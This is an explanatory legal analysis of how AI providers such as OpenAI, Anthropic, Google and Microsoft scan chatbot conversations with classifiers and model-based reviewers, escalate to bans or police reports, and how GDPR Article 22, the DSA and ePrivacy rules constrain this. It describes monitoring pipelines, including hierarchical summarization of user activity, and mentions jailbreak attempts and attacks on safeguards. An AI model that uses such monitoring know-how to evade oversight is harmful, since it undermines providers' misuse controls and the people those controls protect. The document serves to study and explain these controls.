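# Legal limits on using AI systems to police the use of other AI systems

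## How do AI companies detect and punish misuse, and which European rules apply?

Companies that offer AI models and chatbots publish rules on what people may do with them and enforce those rules largely with software. The rules prohibit fraud, malware, harassment, weapons development and much else. When a use looks like a breach, the company that runs the service (the provider) must decide whether the person or organisation using it (the customer) broke the rules, and how to respond. This decision, called misuse adjudication, can lead to anything from a single withheld reply to a permanent ban.

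When such decisions concern a person, they fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Whether it applies to a particular ban depends a good deal on what the software and any humans involved each did before the ban took effect.

Four large providers publish descriptions of their enforcement: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Microsoft, which sells access to models from OpenAI and other companies through its cloud service Azure. The companies' own accounts tend to be more precise about the scanning than about who makes the final decision.

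### One flagged conversation

Suppose a client hires a freelance security tester in Lyon to find out whether outsiders could break into its servers. She asks a chatbot to write working attack code for a newly published software flaw. The job is legitimate, but a criminal would type much the same words. No provider documents every step her request might pass through, so this example combines the processes of several providers.

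Detection begins with a classifier, a model that sorts text or images into categories such as "malware" or "harmless". Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude, instructed or specially trained to detect particular violations. Several run at once during a conversation. Microsoft's classifiers on Azure label harmful material by category and severity. To detect images of child sexual abuse, providers also use hash matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of an uploaded picture and compares it with a database of fingerprints of known material.

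On the Fable models, Anthropic's most capable generally available series, classifiers check every request and everything else the model takes in with it. That includes stored memory, web search results and files, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The tester could therefore trigger a block by uploading a client's log file that she had never opened.

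It is hard to judge intent from one message's score, so some providers have a language model review the flagged material next. Microsoft does this by default. It may sample flagged prompts and replies for review, and an AI model instead of a human reviewer then checks the first analysis and informs the decision on what to do. An employee might review the material if the automated review does not reach the required confidence in a complex case, or if the automated system is unavailable. Microsoft added this AI review to its documentation in November 2024.

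Anthropic has published the most detailed account of how a model can review a customer's activity as a whole. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, addresses a weakness of ordinary classifiers, which can miss conduct that is harmful only in bulk. A request to click a button on a website, for example, could come from someone testing the site or from someone running a click farm to defraud advertisers. In the paper's system, a language model first condenses each exchange, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), into a few hundred tokens on what the user wanted and what happened. It then takes hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, with a harm rating and pointers to representative exchanges. The model's instructions list kinds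 of harm but also require it to flag overtly harmful use outside the list, which is how it caught attempts to buy precursors for explosives.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to determine harm and 98% complete enough. The report on the whole pattern matters more for a ban, but Sumers and colleagues concede that its quality is harder to measure. Reviewers read that report first, and went on to the cited exchanges and a random sample of others only if they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation. The team then measured the model's harm ratings against verdicts from people who had already seen the model's assessment.

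Providers also combine signals over time without any such report. Microsoft scores patterns of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional, for example because the customer keeps trying to talk the model out of its restrictions (a "jailbreak"). OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, a disclosure under the EU's Digital Services Act, describes an automated system that in 2024 tracked each account's history of violations and sent warnings. OpenAI may now also run an extra automated safety check on every request a customer sends to certain models, whatever its subject, if the customer has recently sent many potentially risky requests about cybersecurity or biology. So one request for attack code might briefly delay the tester, while frequent requests over a fortnight could change how the service treats her whole account.

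OpenAI's documents differ on how much human judgement goes into choosing a sanction. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post mainly about violence, contains the firmest commitment to it. The post states that trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in context, because automated systems may miss intent or nuance. OpenAI's general page on moderation, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, says only that staff "may review flagged content". According to the company's report on 2024, software kept the count of violations that could lead to termination, but the individual violations were "typically" the result of manual review.

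Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers developers' access to Gemini, likewise says that authorised employees "may assess" flagged content and confirm or correct its classification according to fixed guidelines. Anthropic refers to both automated systems and human review but does not explain in general which method each sanction requires. For computer use, where Claude operates a computer on the customer's behalf, Sumers and colleagues describe a review of flagged users before enforcement. Outside that case and OpenAI's post on violence, the wording does not rule out sanctions that no person has considered.

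Customers who negotiate extra confidentiality can get even less human review. Microsoft lets approved customers opt out of having their prompts stored for its employees to read. Microsoft says automated review may continue for these customers and can lead to limits on access if it detects severe or recurring abuse. It warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. Google by default exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from human review of abuse logs.

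Users who are penalized may be able to appeal. OpenAI includes an appeal link in its notices of warnings, suspensions and account closures, and in 2024 a human agent reviewed appeals against terminations. Banned Anthropic customers can log in to reach an appeal form, and the company's Safeguards team can then investigate. Microsoft usually gives customers a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspending them, unless the abuse is severe or recurring.

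| Provider | First flag | Review of flagged material | Ban or suspension | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated | Human for suspected violence; elsewhere staff "may" review | In 2024, automated tally of violations that people had typically confirmed | Human in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Automated | For computer use, a language model's summary and then a person; elsewhere a mixture | Mixture, with no general breakdown | Safeguards team can investigate |
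| Google | Mostly automated | Staff "may" assess | Decision-maker not specified | By link; reviewer not specified |
| Microsoft | Automated | Language model by default, a person in some cases | Follows confirmation by the preceding steps | Usually a chance to explain or remedy first |

### From a blocked reply to a report to the police

The mildest intervention changes the answer the customer receives. If a classifier detects a possible attempt to write malware, Anthropic can steer the reply by automatically adding instructions to the system prompt, the background text that guides the model. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the reply altogether.

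Instead of refusing outright, a company can pass a blocked question to a weaker model. If the tester had put her question to Fable 5.2, a classifier would probably have blocked it and the older Opus 4.8 would have answered, with a notice about the switch. Blocked biology questions go to Opus 5 instead. Anthropic calls these safeguards intentionally broad and tells people doing routine cybersecurity work to expect frequent switches. It also charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, including those from its biology classifier, to deter coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Anthropic can take all these measures without finding that the customer did anything wrong. OpenAI likewise says that its safety notices do not by themselves mean it has found a violation.

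A warning goes further because it records a suspicion against the account. For customers who build on Claude through its programming interface (API), Anthropic links warnings to thresholds of violations across the whole account. The next step is to remove a feature. Anthropic developed an option to switch off computer use for accounts that showed signs of misuse. OpenAI can prevent a customer from sharing conversations, and its software may automatically remove custom versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs, from the public store. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, API customers can lose access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities if suspicious activity exceeds a set threshold. The loss is temporary, and customers who cannot wait seven days can contact support.

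Suspension and permanent closure affect a user's access to the whole service. Google lists escalating steps for Gemini developers: an email, limits on use, temporary suspension and, as a last resort for serious violations, permanent closure, which can extend to other Google services. For its consumer products, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* likewise allows restrictions on a person's Google account after repeated violations. Many people use that account for their email and documents. OpenAI may ban a person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. Anthropic still lets banned individuals log in to delete their account or export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. Anthropic imposed 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*.

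One person's conduct can also shut out a whole organisation. Anthropic may put an organisation on hold for unusual activity while a member's own account remains in good standing. Under OpenAI's cybersecurity checks, if a developer attaches an identifier to each end user, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, everyone in the organisation may lose access.

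AI companies report some cases to outside organizations. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, after investigating more thoroughly. In 2024 its human moderators checked suspected child abuse images before the company reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Anthropic shares intelligence about disrupted operations with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate" (Anthropic, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

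### The data and the institutions

Under the GDPR, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person (a human being, not a company). The tester's prompts are personal data when they carry her account details, and so are the classifier's scores for them and any summary of her activity. Her prompts may also contain other people's personal data, such as the names of her client's employees. Even if her name is replaced with a code, the information is still personal data for a company that can link the code to her.

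The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate things about a person, including their behaviour and reliability. An abuse score for an individual's account closely fits this definition. The GDPR allows profiling under certain conditions, and Article 22 adds stricter ones when it results in an automated decision.

Most duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and follows its instructions. When the tester uses a consumer chatbot, the provider is the controller. If she uses an app that another firm has built on the provider's model, that firm is normally the controller and the provider may be its processor. The roles are less clear when the provider searches the app's conversations for breaches of its own rules, because it then seems to be using the data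 for its own purpose. A processor that decides why and how to use the data counts as a controller for that use.

National supervisory authorities, such as the CNIL in France, enforce the GDPR. They investigate complaints, and can order a company to change or stop what it does and fine it. The maximum fine for breaching Article 22 is €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In cross-border cases, the authority of the country where the company has its main European establishment takes the lead. According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic provides Claude.ai in the EU through an Irish company. OpenAI Ireland Limited issued OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The Irish Data Protection Commission is therefore the likely lead authority for both companies, though the tester could still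 complain to the CNIL.

The supervisory authorities meet in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues common guidance and can settle disputes among them with a binding decision. Its guidance is influential but does not bind courts. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has final authority over what the GDPR means. It usually rules when a national court refers a question from a pending case, and its interpretation then binds courts throughout the Union.

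A separate law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), governs online intermediaries and requires platforms to tell users about moderation decisions and give reasons, according to Hayes Solicitors' *Digital Services Act Enters Enforcement Phase and New Compliance Pressures Emerge*. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the DSA, according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026), but this does not settle how much of a chatbot conversation the law covers.

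### Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR has four paragraphs. In paraphrase:

1. People have a right not to be subject to decisions that software alone makes about them, including by profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way.
2. Paragraph 1 does not apply if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller, if EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent.
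3. A controller that relies on contract or consent must protect the person's rights and interests with suitable measures. At a minimum the person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.
4. Decisions that paragraph 2 allows may not rest on especially sensitive data, such as data on health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards must be in place in either case.

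Article 22(1) of the GDPR sets three conditions. First, there must be a *decision*. In a chain of classifier, summary, tally and ban, several steps could count as the decision, and the choice affects which step the law examines. Second, the decision must be *solely automated*, meaning that no person was meaningfully involved in it. A company cannot avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm" without looking. Third, the decision must have a *legal or similarly significant effect*, meaning that it changes the person's legal rights or has an effect of comparable weight. If any condition fails, Article 22 does not apply, but the rest of the GDPR still applies to the monitoring.

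Article 22 protects only natural persons, so a limited company banned by a provider cannot invoke it, however much business the company loses. The tester in Lyon can invoke it because she trades under her own name, even though she uses the account for work. If she were instead an employee of a firm that the provider had blocked as a whole, she would have to show that the decision concerned her as a person and affected her significantly enough.

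## May an AI company scan its customers' conversations for misuse?

A provider needs one legal justification for scanning conversations and another for any sanction that follows. It could scan lawfully and then impose a ban that breaches Article 22. Having an employee carefully decide every ban would not make the scanning lawful if the provider had no right to gather the evidence. Most people whose messages are scanned are never sanctioned, so for them only the scanning needs justifying.

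Scanning ordinary conversations for misuse is probably legal if it is narrow and customers know about it. The company's legal position is weaker for chats about health or politics, for suspicions of crime, and for reports to the police.

### Which lawful basis fits?

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six grounds for using personal data, and a company needs at least one of them. Consent would not work for misuse scanning, since someone planning an attack would refuse it. The contract with the customer is also hard to rely on, even though the customer accepted the usage rules on signing up, because the CJEU set a high bar for this ground in *Meta Platforms* (*Case C-252/21*, 2023), which concerned Facebook's use of data about its users. *EU Top Court*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, explains that a social network can rely on the contract for personalised content only if personalisation is "objectively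 indispensable" to the service. A chatbot can answer questions without checking anyone for misuse, so a provider would struggle to meet that standard.

Providers cannot justify scanning every chat as a legal obligation, because no EU law requires it. Article 8 of the DSA rules out any general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, and the AI Act's duties to manage misuse do not require general monitoring.

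The remaining legal basis is legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f). A controller can rely on it if the interest is legitimate, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override that interest.

Suppose the provider in the Lyon example wants to stop its chatbot from helping with cyberattacks. That interest is easy to defend because the company has a commercial stake in preventing criminal use of its product. Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR also counts the interests of third parties, here the owners of the servers under attack. Recital 49 gives preventing the spread of malicious code as an example of a legitimate interest, although its main subject is the security of networks and the services that run on them.

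Necessity is harder to establish, because the provider must show that it could not reasonably get the same result, just as effectively, with less intrusion. Some layers of monitoring pass this test more easily than others. A classifier that checks the security tester's request, allows or blocks it, and stores nothing is about the least intrusive form of monitoring. Linking her requests over several weeks intrudes further, but the provider can argue that some attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces that a check on single messages would miss. Storing every customer's full conversations for months in case a pattern emerges is much harder to defend, because the provider could keep only the scores and the flagged exchanges. Employees who review those exchanges rarely need to see the customer's name.

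The balancing step depends partly on what customers expect. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. All five companies reserved the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini warned users about it in the interface. Christakis also cites a study in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots. A provider that mentions human review only deep in its privacy policy therefore has weak evidence that users expect such review. Other people named in a chat, such as the employees of the tester's client, may not know that the chat exists.

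Errors also count in the balance. Suppose a provider scans 100 million conversations a day, and in 1,000 of them users seek help with an attack. A classifier that catches all 1,000 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest will also flag about 100,000 innocent conversations, so only about 1% of its flags will be right. The harm is slight if a flag merely sends the question to a weaker model. But the provider needs a better filter before it lets employees read flagged conversations or counts flags toward a ban.

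Even if a provider passes all three steps, a person can still object under Article 21, for reasons particular to his or her situation, to processing that rests on legitimate interests. The provider must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that outweigh the person's. It could probably show such grounds for malware detection, since attackers would be the most eager to opt out.

### What the EDPB has endorsed

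The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) cover a similar practice, in which intermediaries voluntarily look for illegal content. Because no law requires the search, the EDPB considered legitimate interests the most suitable legal basis. It found the interest in protecting users from illegal content clearly legitimate, "in particular" where the content can reach the public. It also warned that detection tools can wrongly implicate people in abuse, and that even a low error rate can produce many mistakes on a very large service. It said providers should pay special attention to children and to what users reasonably expect, and should tell users which interest they pursue and what measures they take.

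The draft urged providers to avoid using personal data as far as possible when detecting illegal content. The EDPB softened this in the final *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which it adopted on 17 September 2026. The change followed a consultation that drew 33 responses, more than half of them from companies and business associations. According to its report on the consultation, the EDPB now acknowledges that detecting illegal content often requires personal data, and it added a paragraph to clarify the lawful basis for voluntary investigations.

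A chatbot differs somewhat from the service the EDPB had in mind, because a request for attack code reaches only the model and endangers outsiders rather than other users. It is also unclear whether chatbots are intermediaries. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores what users type. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2026) raises the question of whether a company can still be an intermediary for text that its own model wrote. This uncertainty matters less for the lawful basis, because the three-step test in Article 6(1)(f) applies to any private controller, whether or not it is an intermediary.

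The EDPB's endorsement does not cover scanning for conduct that breaks the provider's rules but no law, though the EDPB did not rule out such scanning either. In a footnote to the draft, it observed that the efforts it was discussing are narrower than "content moderation", which under the DSA also covers material that merely breaches a service's terms. In 2024 the CJEU held, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that sold members' data to sponsors, that even a purely commercial interest can be legitimate if it is not contrary to law.

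A provider can probably monitor conversations for breaches of its terms, but the strength of its justification depends on the purpose of each rule. A rule against malware protects outsiders from serious harm. A rule against using the chatbot's answers to train a competing model protects the provider's revenue, and a rule against erotic fiction may protect little more than its image. Reading private conversations is harder to justify for the last two rules.

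In practice, it is hard to tell in advance whether a request is illegal or only against the provider's rules. French criminal law punishes people who hold or supply hacking tools without a legitimate reason, such as security research. The same code could therefore be lawful for a security tester and criminal for someone else. A classifier receives only the code and perhaps a claim about its purpose, so a provider cannot confine its scanning to illegal requests. The provider would do better to justify each category of rule separately than to cite "safety" as the interest behind all of them.

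### Health, politics and suspected offences

People tell chatbots about their symptoms, their medication and their politics. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal such things unless one of its own exceptions applies, and legitimate interests are not among them. A provider with a sound legal basis under Article 6 for scanning conversations can therefore still breach Article 9.

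The CJEU read this prohibition broadly in *Meta Platforms*. As McDermott notes, even a record of visits to certain websites may reveal sensitive data. The CJEU also held that the company's intentions are irrelevant, and that if it collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers all of the data. Taken literally, the prohibition would cover nearly any scan of conversations with a general-purpose chatbot, because software cannot set medical conversations aside without first reading them.

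The exceptions to Article 9 offer limited help. A customer's explicit consent might cover her own health data, but not those of a sister whose illness she describes. The exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law. According to the EDPB's consultation report, the final guidelines recognise content moderation as a substantial public interest, but in connection with notices of illegal content and Article 22. A provider that used that passage to justify voluntary scanning under Article 9 would be stretching it. One respondent to the consultation complained that applying Article 9 to data processed incidentally could hinder the removal of harmful material.

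The CJEU adopted a more practical reading in *GC and Others* (2019), a case about links in Google's search results. It held that Articles 9 and 10 bind a search engine only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a link. A provider could argue by analogy that a malware classifier does not violate Article 9 merely by processing a diagnosis without identifying it. The analogy is much weaker for a classifier that looks for signs of suicidal intent, because its purpose is to infer something about a person's health.

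Article 10 of the GDPR covers personal data "relating to criminal convictions and offences". A private company may process such data only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. It is unclear whether this rule covers abuse flags. Even without a conviction, a file stating that a named customer tried to break into a computer system looks much more like data on an offence than a score labelled "breach of malware policy", which records a breach of contract. Because national law can provide the authorisation, what a company is allowed to process may differ between France and Ireland.

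The European Data Protection Board points to recital 56 of the Digital Services Act, which makes clear that the Act gives hosting services no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes. A cautious provider would record breaches of its own rules and leave conclusions about criminal guilt to the authorities, though labelling a record as a rule breach would not change the information it contains.

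### Reports to the police

Blocking an attack keeps the provider's own product from causing harm, but sending the chat to the police serves a different purpose. In paragraph 124 of *Meta Platforms*, which the EDPB quotes, the CJEU held that sharing information with law enforcement to prevent, detect and prosecute crime is in principle not a legitimate interest of a private company like Meta. The court called that aim "unrelated to its economic and commercial activity". A company may still share data where a legal obligation objectively requires it. *European Court of Justice in Facebook Ruling Clarifies Interplay* (2023), a Clifford Chance briefing, treats the judgment as a challenge to companies that rely on legitimate interests for such disclosures.

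The words "in principle" leave some room for exceptions. Recital 50 of the GDPR describes reporting possible criminal acts to an authority in individual cases as a legitimate interest, and the EDPB discusses the circumstances in separate guidelines from 2024. One way to reconcile the two is to distinguish chance discoveries from systematic searches. On that reading, a provider could report a threat it came across while checking for misuse, but it could not scan everyone's conversations to supply the police with information. No court has yet considered that reading in a case about a chatbot.

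Reporting is easier to justify when someone's life is threatened. Article 18 of the DSA requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right about ChatGPT, OpenAI must report such cases and can rely on that legal obligation. If they are wrong, it would have to rely on recital 50 of the GDPR or on the ground in Article 6 of the GDPR for protecting a person's vital interests.

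On 3 April 2026, a French police tactical unit in Strasbourg arrested a 37-year-old man who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Particle News reported that the police found no weapon and that prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems and was hospitalized involuntarily. The FBI passed the alert to France. Particle News wrote that the FBI had detected the exchange, but Ground News wrote that OpenAI had reported it.

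The second part of Christakis's *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) describes the Strasbourg episode as one of three recent ones that show the stakes of police referrals by AI companies. Christakis finds that the criteria for referrals, how many are made and how often they are wrong are almost entirely hidden from the public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether referrals are still exceptions or have become routine.

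### When the customer is a business

Suppose the tester uses an app that a French software firm has built on a provider's model. Contracts for business services usually name the firm as controller and the AI provider as processor, but their legal roles depend more on what each does with the data than on the contract's labels.

If the software firm asks the provider to filter out malware requests, chooses the settings and receives the results, the provider is a processor, and the firm must establish the lawful basis. If the provider scans the same requests to enforce its own rules, decides what to look for and can cut off the user or the whole app, it is pursuing its own purpose, and Article 28(10) of the GDPR makes it a controller for the monitoring. If the customer cannot change or withdraw the instruction to scan, the provider is hardly acting on the customer's instructions, even if the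 contract says it is. The automated review that Microsoft may continue after a customer opts out of human review therefore looks like Microsoft's own processing.

A provider in this position needs its own lawful basis for the monitoring and must make sure that end users are told about it, in practice by the software firm. Some of those users will not know whose model the app runs on, so it is harder to argue that they expected the provider to check their messages. The software firm also needs a justification for letting the provider use the data in this way. A hospital or law firm with duties of secrecy may find that difficult.

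OpenAI can use identifiers to cut off a single end user instead of a whole organisation, but the identifiers also reduce privacy because OpenAI can use them to build up a history of that person's requests.

### Impact assessments and retention

A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR before it starts high-risk processing. This written analysis covers the planned processing, whether it is necessary and proportionate, what risks it creates for people and how the controller will reduce them. Article 35 gives as examples large-scale use of sensitive data and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions about them. Scanning conversations with a popular chatbot can easily involve both. If a high risk remains after the planned safeguards, the controller must consult the supervisory authority before starting the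 processing.

The EDPB adds that the largest services will likely have to carry out an assessment once they identify systemic risks under the DSA. This now affects ChatGPT, as a designated search engine. But companies do not have to publish their assessments, so customers rarely learn how a provider weighed their interests.

The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping abuse data, but a company may keep them in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. Christakis found that providers may keep chats that a person has reviewed for up to three years after the user deletes them, and safety scores for up to seven. Temporary chats are also kept for a short time so that the company can check for abuse. A long period can make sense for a confirmed ban, since the provider wants to recognise the person if they return, but it makes little sense for a flag that a reviewer has rejected or that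 nobody has checked. A single retention period for all safety scores would therefore be hard to justify under the GDPR.

### Are chatbot conversations confidential communications?

The ePrivacy Directive (Directive 2002/58/EC) protects some communications more strongly than the GDPR does. It prohibits anyone other than the users from intercepting or storing their communications without their consent, unless a law authorises it, so a company's legitimate interest is not enough. Since 21 December 2020 the directive has also covered messaging apps, webmail and internet calls.

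An ordinary chatbot conversation probably falls outside these rules. They protect communication between people, which the EDPB's draft, quoting the DSA, describes as "between a finite number of persons determined by the sender". Someone who writes to a chatbot is writing to software, and the company that runs it is more like the other party to the conversation than a carrier of messages. The CJEU has not ruled on the point. But if several people share a group chat with the bot, or an assistant inside a messaging app reads what a friend has written, the messages between the people are interpersonal communications, whatever the bot does with them.

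The only EU-wide exception that would let a provider scan that kind of chat is limited to child sexual abuse. It had existed since 2021 but lapsed on 3 April 2026. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) records that members had rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced the next day that they would continue scanning, according to PPC Land (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1881* (2026) restored the exception in July. It runs until 3 April 2028 and does not apply to end-to-end encrypted messages, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026).

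Its conditions are much more specific than those in Article 6(1)(f). The adopted wording, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires an impact assessment and consultation with the supervisory authority, subject to a transition period. A person must confirm any suspected grooming or previously unknown image before the company reports it. The company must delete the data within 12 months of identifying the suspected abuse. Software that scans text may detect patterns that point to abuse but must not be able to work out the substance of the conversation. A language model that summarises chats, like the one Sumers and colleagues describe, could hardly meet that condition.

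The regulation lifts the ban on interception, but companies still need a lawful basis under the GDPR. It also does not cover searches of private messages for malware or fraud.

Negotiators are still working on permanent rules. In late November, Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that Parliament was insisting on targeted monitoring with a judge's approval, against the wishes of the Commission and the Council. The next negotiating session is due on 8 December 2026, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). If negotiators don't reach an agreement there, the temporary exception stays in force until it expires in 2028.

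## Which automated sanctions does Article 22 cover?

Article 22 probably covers an automatic, permanent ban on an individual's paid account, but almost certainly not a single blocked reply. Suspensions and lost features are less clear, and whether Article 22 covers them can depend on how the customer earns a living.

No court has ruled on an AI company's automated ban. Dutch courts have decided cases about Uber drivers and a user of X, but the leading interpretation of Article 22 comes from a dispute over a credit score.

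### The credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes the person will behave as others in the group did. After SCHUFA supplied negative information about a woman identified in court papers as OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

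OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her request. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision under Article 22, or whether only the lender's refusal could be one.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the score's effect, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. The score therefore played a "determining role" and affected the applicant significantly, even though the bank, not SCHUFA, sent the refusal.

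The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its score, and the bank generally could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Two companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

The ruling applies where a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The court did not say how often the third party must follow the score. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders. The same score could fall outside Article 22 if banks used it as one factor among several.

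### A ban on automated decisions that nobody has to invoke

Article 22 gives people a "right" not to be subject to certain automated decisions, and the word suggests that they must claim it. CIPL (2017), a data policy think tank, argued that this reading fitted the text and legislative history better and would protect people without obstructing modern data processing. On this view, a provider could ban customers automatically and review only the cases of those who objected.

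The CJEU took the opposite view in the SCHUFA case. It called Article 22(1) a "prohibition in principle" and held that a company can infringe it even if the person affected does not invoke it. An automated decision within its scope is unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) applies. The breach is therefore the same whether or not a banned customer complains, and a supervisory authority can examine a provider's whole system of bans instead of one person's case. The authority may well fine the provider too. The EDPB's draft guidelines on fines, announced on 21 September 2026, propose a strong presumption in favour of a fine whenever a breach is more than minor.

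### When one system scores and another acts

The SCHUFA judgment changes little when a single AI company runs the whole process. Suppose a classifier flags messages, a second program counts the flags, and the account closes automatically at the fifth. The closure is the provider's own automated decision. The provider has the flags and the rule for counting them, so it can explain the result, and there is no gap in legal protection. There is also little reason to treat each flag as a separate decision, because the first four changed nothing for the customer and she can dispute all five when she contests the closure.

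The judgment matters more when the score passes between companies. For example, the French software firm's app runs on a provider's model. The provider's software rates one of the app's users as high-risk and sends the rating to the firm, whose own software then closes her account. The firm can tell her that she received a bad rating but not why, which leaves her in much the same position as OQ. If the firm closes nearly every account with that rating, the rating is probably a decision under Article 22, and the provider cannot defend itself by saying that the firm closed the account. This assumes that the provider produces the rating as a controller and not on the firm's instructions.

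The judgment applies less clearly to a score that goes to an employee of the same company. The EDPB wrote in its 2025 draft guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR that a decision to remove content would still be solely automated if the human "draws strongly", in the CJEU's phrase, on the algorithm's recommendation. That goes further than the SCHUFA case, which concerned a bank that could not see how the score came about. An employee of the provider can read the conversation. If she reads it carefully and agrees with the classifier, the outcome is the same as if she had approved the ban without reading it. A high rate of agreement is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it does not prove that the software decided alone.

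It probably doesn't matter that SCHUFA predicted what people would do, while an account's misuse score mostly assesses what its user has already done. Article 22 covers automated processing in general, and the misuse score also fits the definition of profiling. A filter that blocks a message regardless of who sends it is harder to call profiling, because it assesses the text more than the person.

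### Is ending a contract enough?

If closing an account is itself a legal effect, a banned customer does not have to show that she lost income or suffered in any other way.

The most detailed guidance comes from the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, which adopted the final version of its guidelines on automated decisions in February 2018. The EDPB still relied on them in its 2025 draft. The Working Party regarded a change to someone's rights under a contract as a legal effect, and its first example was the cancellation of a contract. Permanently closing a subscriber's account seems to fit, because the software ends her right to use the service.

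The SCHUFA ruling partly supports this, because it expressly covers scores that a third party uses to terminate a contract. But OQ had been refused a loan, and the CJEU found only that such a score affects a person "at the very least" significantly. It did not have to decide whether ending a contract is always a legal effect.

A provider has a weak defence if it argues that a ban merely applies a contract that lets it close accounts for breaking the rules. Almost any lawful cancellation relies on a term or statute that permits it, and the customer still loses her rights.

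The better objection is that the literal reading covers too much. People who open a free chatbot account usually have a contract too, because they accept terms of use. If every termination counted, Article 22 would apply to the automatic closure of an account that someone had used once and forgotten. The Working Party also wrote that the provision covers only effects with a serious impact, so a court might require even legal effects to reach some minimum level of seriousness. However, the legislature attached the words "similarly significantly" only to non-legal effects, which suggests that it considered a change in legal rights serious enough already.

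On balance, a paying customer with a permanent ban has a good argument that she needs to show nothing more, though the argument is weaker for the holder of a free account. Contract rights do not help someone the provider refuses to accept as a customer, for instance because its software recognises a person it banned earlier. They also help little against measures that leave the contract in force, at least where the terms never promised an answer to every request.

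### What makes an effect "similarly significant"?

For everything else, the Working Party's test asks what a decision could do to a person. The decision must have the potential to do at least one of the following:

- significantly affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices;
- have a prolonged or permanent impact on the person;
- in the most extreme cases, exclude the person or lead to discrimination.

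The Working Party set a high threshold, requiring an effect comparable to a legal one. The word "similarly" was new in the GDPR; the 1995 directive it replaced mentioned only significant effects. The Working Party's examples are decisions about credit, access to health services, jobs and university places. It admitted that it was difficult to be precise, and added that a measure with little impact on most people can be significant for minorities or vulnerable adults.

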